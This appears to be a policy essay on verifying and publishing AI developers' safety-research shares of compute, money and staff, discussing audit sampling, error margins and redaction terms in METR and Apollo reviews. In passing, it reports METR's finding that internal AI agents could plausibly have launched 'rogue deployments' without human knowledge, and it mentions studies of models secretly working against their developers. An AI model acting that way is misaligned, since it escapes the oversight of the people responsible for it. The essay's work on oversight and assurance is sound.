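Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much than let real capability work escape a limit. They say the safest definition of what the limit covers would include everything an AI company does, but they prefer a narrower one because it lets companies spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because serving customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. If auditors found the narrower definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the exemptions for safety research and narrow product development.

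The rule has two drawbacks as a way to measure the safety share. It puts safety research in the same category as narrow product development, since neither counts as capability work, so a safety figure would need a separate line for each. It also gives a company no credit for research that serves both safety and capabilities, so a company that wanted a higher safety share would have a reason to avoid such research even when it was the most useful kind.

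Reporting mixed work separately would solve the second problem. An official enforcing a cap could add the mixed work to the capability total, and other readers could add it to the safety share to get a more generous count.

The proposal's wording also needs tightening. Larsen and Dean describe capability work as having "any" positive effect on capabilities, other research as having "minimal" effects, and the safety part of internal model use as having no "significant" ones, so a project with a small effect could count as capability work or not. They think the exact definition matters little as long as work outside the capability category can't advance capabilities much. That is reasonable for a cap, but two assurers who read the words differently could report quite different safety shares for the same company.

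*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests that companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for "transparent" safety research. Auditors would check that the company had published all the code and outputs from that 25%, with limited exceptions, so they would not have to decide whether a project was really about safety. A company would have little reason to use this compute for capability research, because its rivals would get the results too, and readers of the published work could spot flagrant cases.

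An outsider can check whether research was published much more easily than why it was done. But the rule would measure how much research a company published, and some important safety research shouldn't be published. Tests of whether a model can help someone build a weapon, for example, would need one of the exceptions.

### Two things an assurer must establish

According to Lifland, the assurer has to confirm both that the company used the compute in its records as it claims and that it used no other compute.

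For the first part, an assurer could pick entries from the log at random, compare them with the code and datasets they refer to, and interview the people responsible. For the second, the assurer needs evidence from outside the log, such as purchase contracts, cloud invoices and electricity bills. If the contracts cover 500,000 chips and the log covers 450,000, the company has to explain the difference.

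Lifland regards the second check as essential for almost any limit on AI research, because a limit means little if outsiders can't see some of the compute. The check matters much less for a safety share. For example, a company might report 100 units of compute, with 15 for capability research and 4 for safety, when its report omits another 10 units of capability research.

true capability share = (15 + 10) / 110 = 22.7%

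true safety share = 4 / 110 = 3.6%

The omission makes the capability figure badly wrong but barely changes the safety share. Misclassified work mainly distorts the safety share. If 2 of the 4 safety units were really capability research, the safety share would halve, while the capability share would rise only from 15% to 17%.

An assurer checking only the safety share could therefore spend most of its time on the safety projects. It could confirm that a company used at least a certain number of chip-hours for safety without seeing any of the capability research. Developers might accept this much more readily than a full VCAD.

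An assurer who asked to read the code behind every large training job would probably meet resistance from developers, which could be a serious obstacle. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised employee-like access to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. According to thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them everything that "employee-like" suggests, partly to protect intellectual property.

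The technology for checking compute without trusting the company is less advanced than the United Nations document might suggest. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), a LessWrong post, David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, writes that the technical tools for verifying an international treaty are not ready. He expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. The two assessments are compatible because countries that distrust each other need tools that work without much cooperation, while a developer that has hired an assurer can open its logs and contracts to the assurer.

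### How precise could the figure be?

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic procedure is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a limit on capability research would give companies a strong incentive to mislead the auditor. They argue that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had that incentive.

Their summary of the claim does not specify what the 6% is a percentage of, and whether the method can measure safety research at all depends on this. The table applies three possible meanings to their imaginary company and to a company that reports using 15% of its compute for capability research, the level of a cap they discuss. The second row assumes that any error in the capability figure is matched by an opposite error in the safety figure.

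| What the 6% is measured against | Capability research reported as 64% | Safety research reported as 4% | Capability research reported as 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute | 58–70% | 0–10% | 9–21% |
| Capability research compute | 60.2–67.8% | 0.2–7.8% | 14.1–15.9% |
| Each category's own figure | 60.2–67.8% | 3.8–4.2% | 14.1–15.9% |

The first meaning seems most likely, because an auditor looking for undeclared capability research would naturally state how much it might have missed as a share of all the company's compute. In that case, the auditor could not distinguish a safety share of 4%, which is roughly Anthropic's, from zero.

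The third meaning would make the safety figure very precise, which is hard to believe because the smaller category will nearly always have the larger relative error. If an auditor puts a project that uses 0.5% of all compute in the wrong category, the safety figure changes by an eighth of its value, while the capability figure changes by less than a hundredth.

A regulator could still enforce a 15% cap if reported figures were off by up to six points. A company that reported 64% would clearly be over the cap, and one that reported 9% or less would comply. The regulator could not be sure about a company that reported 20%, as the imaginary company does after its shift, because the true figure could be between 14% and 26%. It could set the reporting limit at 9% to be safe, or keep it at 15% and accept that a company at the limit might be using 21%. Even with this error, a fall from 64% to 15%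 would show that the company had cut its capability research by well over half.

The same error would make changes in safety research hard to track. The imaginary company's safety share nearly triples, from 4% to 11%, but the possible ranges are 0–10% and 5–17%. Because these ranges overlap, a reader could not be certain that the share had grown at all.

An assurer could measure the safety share much more precisely by examining the safety projects directly. It could draw 30 of them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its chip-hours, just as auditors sample invoices in proportion to their dollar value. If all 30 were safety research, the assurer could be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the reported safety compute was something else. For a company with a safety share of 4%, that is 0.4 percentage points of total compute. If one of the 30 was not safety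 research, the limit would rise to about 15%, or 0.6 points.

This calculation requires the assurer to draw the sample itself and to be able to recognise safety research. The assurer could still misclassify projects, particularly borderline ones. But a sample of 30 would easily distinguish 4% from zero, while an estimate with a general error of six points would not.

### Checking money and headcount

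Accountants distinguish between limited and reasonable assurance, and the difference applies to all three measures of safety resources. For limited assurance, they mostly question managers and look for implausible figures. They then report that they found nothing to suggest a material error, meaning one large enough to affect a reader's decisions. For reasonable assurance, they test the underlying records much more thoroughly and give their opinion that the figures are correct in all material respects. Listed companies need this high level of assurance for their annual accounts, but it doesn't guarantee that the figures contain no material errors.

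Auditors often begin by treating an error of about 5% of a company's pre-tax profit as material. An auditor of compute figures would also have to choose which figure to measure errors against. If they ignored errors below 5% of all compute, they could approve a reported safety share of 4% when the true share was zero. If they set the threshold at 5% of the safety figure itself, they would have to look for errors as small as 0.2 percentage points.

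Money is the easiest of the three to check in total, because auditors already examine what a listed company spends on research. An assurer would only have to check how much of it went to safety, by tracing a sample of invoices and salaries to particular teams. Most of the disagreement would probably be about shared costs. Suppose a company spends $2 billion directly on research, including $100 million on safety, and another $400 million on buildings and administration. If it divides the shared costs in proportion to direct spending, safety gets 5% of them and the safety budget is $120 million. If it divides them by headcount, and safety researchers make up 15% of the staff, the budget is $160 million. Both methods are defensible, so a reporting rule should choose one.

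Payroll and tax records would show how many people a company employs, and an assurer could confirm the number without understanding AI research. Deciding who works on safety takes more judgement, but the group is small enough to interview everyone. If a company reported 150 safety researchers, half-hour interviews with all of them would take 75 hours. Nobody could check a log of every job on 500,000 chips as thoroughly.

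The main difficulty with headcount is people who divide their time. A researcher who spends three days a week on safety should count as 0.6 of a post, but few researchers are likely to record their hours that carefully. Companies that claim research tax credits already have to estimate how much of their employees' time qualifies and defend the estimate if the tax authority questions it. An assurer could accept similar evidence, such as project records and managers' estimates, and compare it with what the researchers say.

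An assurer could therefore probably give reasonable assurance on total spending and staff numbers from the first year, and limited assurance on the part that goes to safety. California's law on greenhouse gas emissions uses a similar progression, requiring limited assurance at first on emissions from a company's own sources and purchased energy, and reasonable assurance from 2030.

Compute reports would need a lighter check if they came out every two weeks, because nobody could complete 26 full audits a year. Auditors of US listed companies already combine light and full checks, reviewing the quarterly accounts briefly and auditing the annual ones in full. Developers could arrange the same for their compute figures, but accountants need suitable criteria for either kind of check. Until the industry or a regulator agrees on a definition of safety research, they could confirm only that a company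 had followed its own definition.

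## What can an assurer tell the public?

Once an assurer has checked a developer's figure, it has to decide how much of its work to publish. Suppose it finds that a developer devoted 6% of its research compute to safety last quarter. It could publish any of the following.

| Output | What the public would learn |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place |
| Notice of a review | Who reviewed the figure, why and when |
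| Pass or fail | The share was at least 5% |
| Summary with reasons | The share, the definition, the kinds of evidence and the main doubts |
| Full report with redactions | All of this, plus the projects examined, the errors found and any disputes with the company |

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses a similar scale, without the pass or fail. It warns that a bare notice that a review took place could create a false sense of security, because people may assume that a company willing to undergo a review must have good practices. A summary takes less work than a full report and exposes fewer secrets, but readers can't examine the evidence, and the company and the assurer may argue over what to include. A company might want to omit a near miss that revealed a serious weakness because nobody was hurt. With safety resources, they might argue over whether to mention that a team lost half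 its chips for a month and got them back before the quarter ended.

The paper recommends detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would control the text, and the company could remove only narrow categories of sensitive information.

### One audit, two reports

Companies that store other firms' data have a standard way to report audits to both customers and the public. They hire an accounting firm to examine their controls, such as the rules on who can open a customer's files. The detailed SOC 2 report describes the system and usually lists the auditor's tests and what each one found. The company gives it to customers and others who need it, normally under a confidentiality agreement. A SOC 3 report gives the auditor's opinion without the tests and their results, and the company can put it on its website.

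Suppose the auditor checks 40 people who have left the company and finds that two could still log in. The SOC 2 report would list this failure. If the auditor still thought the controls worked well overall, readers of the SOC 3 report would see a favourable opinion and no mention of the two former employees.

For safety resources, the regulator could receive the detailed version of the assurer's report and the public could receive the short one. This arrangement works for data storage partly because the American accountants' professional body publishes the criteria, so readers of the short version can look up what the auditor checked. Safety research has no shared criteria yet, so the public would learn much less from a favourable opinion on the share of resources a developer devotes to safety.

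### Four companies that could leave quietly

AI developers have begun to accept outside reviews, though none has yet been a review of safety resources. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and wide-ranging information about how they used and monitored AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made these deployments very hard to stop.

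METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could use, and METR wrote a single public report. The companies had no right to approve that report, which METR considers an improvement on its earlier agreements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor changes in response.

But a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not announce that it had left. Suppose ten companies join a review on these terms and three have serious problems. If two of those three leave, readers of the public report will think that one company in eight has a serious problem, when the true figure is three in ten.

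Announcing departures would prevent this mistake, but it could also deter companies from joining. A company that left because its staff were too busy would look as though it had something to hide. Letting companies leave silently was therefore a reasonable concession in a first trial. Silent departures would matter less if safety figures came out every quarter under each company's name, because readers would notice when a company's figures were missing.

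Companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR marked a removal only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without being marked.

METR is unusually frank about how its working relationships with the companies affected what it published. It says it objected to relatively few redactions, sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. An assurer of safety resources that avoided comparisons could still confirm each company's figure, but customers and job applicants would have to make the comparisons themselves.

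### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR's second large review examined one company in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave them figures on training and compute, test scores for unreleased models, internal forecasts and interviews with employees.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate from test scores alone was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

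The full report ran to about 100 pages, according to a METR post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide. It concluded that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considered ideal.

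*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow the company's research. This loss is particularly unfortunate because METR's understanding had changed several times as it received more detailed information. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but readers who have only that conclusion can't tell how easily it might change.

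Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions, though he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision, though it was still weighing the arguments.

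Commercial sensitivity is a good reason to withhold research methods, which a rival could copy, but a poor reason to withhold a safety share, because a rival that copied a high one would have less compute left for capability research. A company might still invoke it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material, a month after the company published its own safety share of 6%. An assurer that wants to publish a compute figure should therefore have the agreement name that figure in advance.

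METR's work at Anthropic also produced the best example of what an assurer can add. Anthropic had published a report on its models' risks in August and shown METR a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also thought a speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

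Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but outsiders could not have known how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. With similar wording, a developer whose safety share fell from 9% to 5.1% could truthfully report it as "above 5%" both times, and only someone who had seen the real figures could correct the impression that nothing had changed.

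In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, a post that gives only her own views, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that an evaluator's judgement is no substitute for evidence. She writes that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If the public sees only an expert's verdict, it can't help develop better methods.

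Her objection is persuasive for judgements about danger, but less so for a verified safety share. An assurer can count chip-hours, and needs judgement mainly to decide which projects are safety research. If the definition of safety research is public, other people can argue about it without seeing the projects.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Under the terms Apollo announced, which thezvi quotes, a team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models could secretly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this. Apollo will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it could not assess.

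OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them.

The rule for employees' statements is stricter. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

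A similar rule could matter a lot in a review of safety resources. If a researcher told the assurer that her team had lost its chips to a training run for three weeks, the assurer could check the compute log and publish what it found. But if she said that a manager had told staff to label a capability project as safety research, there might be no record to check. The public might learn only that the company had declined to attest to something an employee said. The rule has a legitimate purpose, since employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours. A fairer version would let the assurer publish the general subject of the statement and the company's reply.

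The other three agreements would give the public different amounts of information. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It will assess the company's monitoring more broadly only if the two agree on the scope. Transluce will spend six weeks on OpenAI's alignment tests but can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though it plans to publish some findings.

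According to the blog, the agreements are welcome but don't fulfil the pledge of employee-like access that OpenAI's Sam Altman made in September. The assessors are there for short pilots, can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and can speak only to certain people. Three former OpenAI safety researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled outside auditors negotiating with the company for small improvements in access and asking his colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise.

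OpenAI replies that its procedures balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that no standard yet exists for such assessments. That may justify some of the limits on access, but it doesn't explain why, according to the blog, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Checking how much compute OpenAI gives its safety teams would be part of assessing that.

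### Who can cut what

The company's power to remove text has varied a great deal between reviews, even when METR wrote them about the same company.

| Review | What the company could remove | What readers learn about the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers, May 2026 | Any non-public information about itself | METR marked a cut only if it thought the information highly relevant to its conclusions |
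| METR on Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | Any part, or the whole review | METR stated that there were no cuts |
| METR on Anthropic's speed-up, November 2026 | Any non-public information | METR described every cut that was important to its conclusions |
| METR's continuing work inside Anthropic | Limited categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | METR can describe the cuts and dispute them |
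| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions |

The second row comes from Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have blocked this METR review entirely, but it removed nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. In the next row, Anthropic had a narrower power and removed most of the best evidence. The number of cuts is therefore a poor guide to an assurer's independence. An assurer that knows the company can block publication may also soften its criticism in advance, which would not show up as a cut.

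The most promising terms are in the fourth row, which covers METR's new employee-level access. METR can publish without Anthropic's prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR can also explain what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

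A ban on removing findings because they are unfavourable is hard to enforce by itself, since a company can nearly always give another reason, such as the risk of revealing a training run. It would be safer if the company and the assurer agreed which figures to publish before anyone knew the results. The company could then still keep its chip counts private, but it could not wait to see the share of resources it spends on safety before deciding whether to publish it.

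When an assurer removes something, it should tell readers whether the removal affects the conclusion. METR has done similar work on companies' own documents. In October 2025, for example, it reviewed redacted and unredacted drafts of an Anthropic risk report and commented on the company's decisions about what to remove. An assurer could do the same for a developer that publishes its own safety figures, and this review would cost much less than a full audit.

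### Who pays, and who chooses

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It relies on donations, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*. But it still depends on developers' goodwill, because they give it access to their models and free tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

Despite that dependence, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, it said that a section of the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). It objected to how Anthropic interpreted a staff survey, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

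Accounting firms take fees from the companies they audit, so they have a reason to please those companies. But a large firm can survive the loss of one client, and it can be sued or lose its licence for a bad audit. A nonprofit that studies only frontier AI has a handful of developers it could study and would find it much harder to replace one.

Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. *Embedded Assessments* would also rule out payments that depend on the result, require evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, and consider a waiting period before they can join the developer or one of its competitors. Conflicts can also arise between companies. According to a press report cited in the blog on OpenAI's agreements, OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire refused. An assurer that might accept such an offer has a reason to stay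 on good terms with the company it reviews.

The power to choose the assurer may matter more than the fee. In all three cases the developers took part voluntarily, so they could decline to repeat the review or look for a friendlier reviewer. Anthropic has also created three levels of evaluator, and only those at the lowest level, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish their results. A company could therefore truthfully advertise an outside review even if it could block publication of the results.

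A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the assurer from an approved list and setting the fee. Without a regulator, a developer could appoint an assurer for several years and promise to explain publicly any decision it made to end the appointment early.

### What audit laws would put before the public

A law can require an audit without giving the public much of the result. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. *Embedded Assessments* notes that these developers must also hire an independent auditor each year to check that they comply with these rules. The auditor would have to consider safety spending only if it affected compliance, for instance because the framework promised a certain amount. Even then, the public would benefit only if someone published the auditor's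 findings as well as the framework.

Under California's AB 1405, as drafted in 2025, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and accept reports of misconduct. This would help the public check an auditor's background, but the audit report would go to the company that commissioned it. Another California bill, SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI systems. These organisations would have reported each year to the legislature and the attorney general, but they would have aggregated their information about AI models, so the reports would have been a poor source for one developer's safety share.

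The FRONTIER Act goes further than the two California bills because it would make companies publish their verification reports, with redactions. But none of these measures requires a figure for safety resources. To make one public, a legislature would have to specify and define the figure, and require publication whether the result was good or bad.

### A model statement

Suppose an assurer has examined the invented company Example AI and measured a safety share of 6%. It could publish the following.

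> In our opinion, Example AI used at least 5% of its research compute for safety research, as defined in the attachment, between 1 July and 30 September 2026. This share was lower than in the previous quarter because total research compute grew, while the compute used for safety did not fall. We chose the projects we examined and saw every record we requested. At the company's request, we removed only chip counts and project names, which did not affect our conclusion. The company paid us a fixed fee and could neither block this statement nor end our work without a public notice.

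The assurer gives 5% rather than 6% to allow for errors. Even if the assurer found no errors in a sample of 30 safety projects, about 10% of the reported safety compute could still be in doubt, and excluding it would lower the share to 5.4%. The 5% claim would still hold if some research was missing from the company's log, as long as the true total was no more than 8% above the recorded one (5.4 / 108 = 5%).

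A reader could conclude that Example AI devoted at least 5% of its research compute to safety over the whole quarter, not just in its best week. If the company's accounts showed that it spent $3 billion on research compute that quarter, the reader could estimate that at least $150 million went to safety, assuming each unit of compute cost the same.

Readers can learn from the statement's second sentence that the share fell without any cut in safety compute, which they couldn't learn from a published percentage. The assurer can confirm this without revealing the number of chips. Rivals would learn that research compute had grown, but not by how much. A company that considered even this too revealing could ask to delay the statement by six months.

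The reader could not conclude that 5% was enough, or that the research was good. The true share might be 5.5% or 9%, so two statements of "at least 5%" would not show which developer did more, even if both used the same definition. Because a compute share can understate work that relies mainly on researchers, the assurer should publish a similar statement about staff.

The assurer and the company should also agree on the wording for a bad result before the work begins. If the assurer found a share of 3%, for example, it could replace the first sentence with a statement that it could not confirm a share of at least 5%, and explain whether the share was lower or the records were inadequate. Otherwise the company could agree to publish only the quarters with good results.
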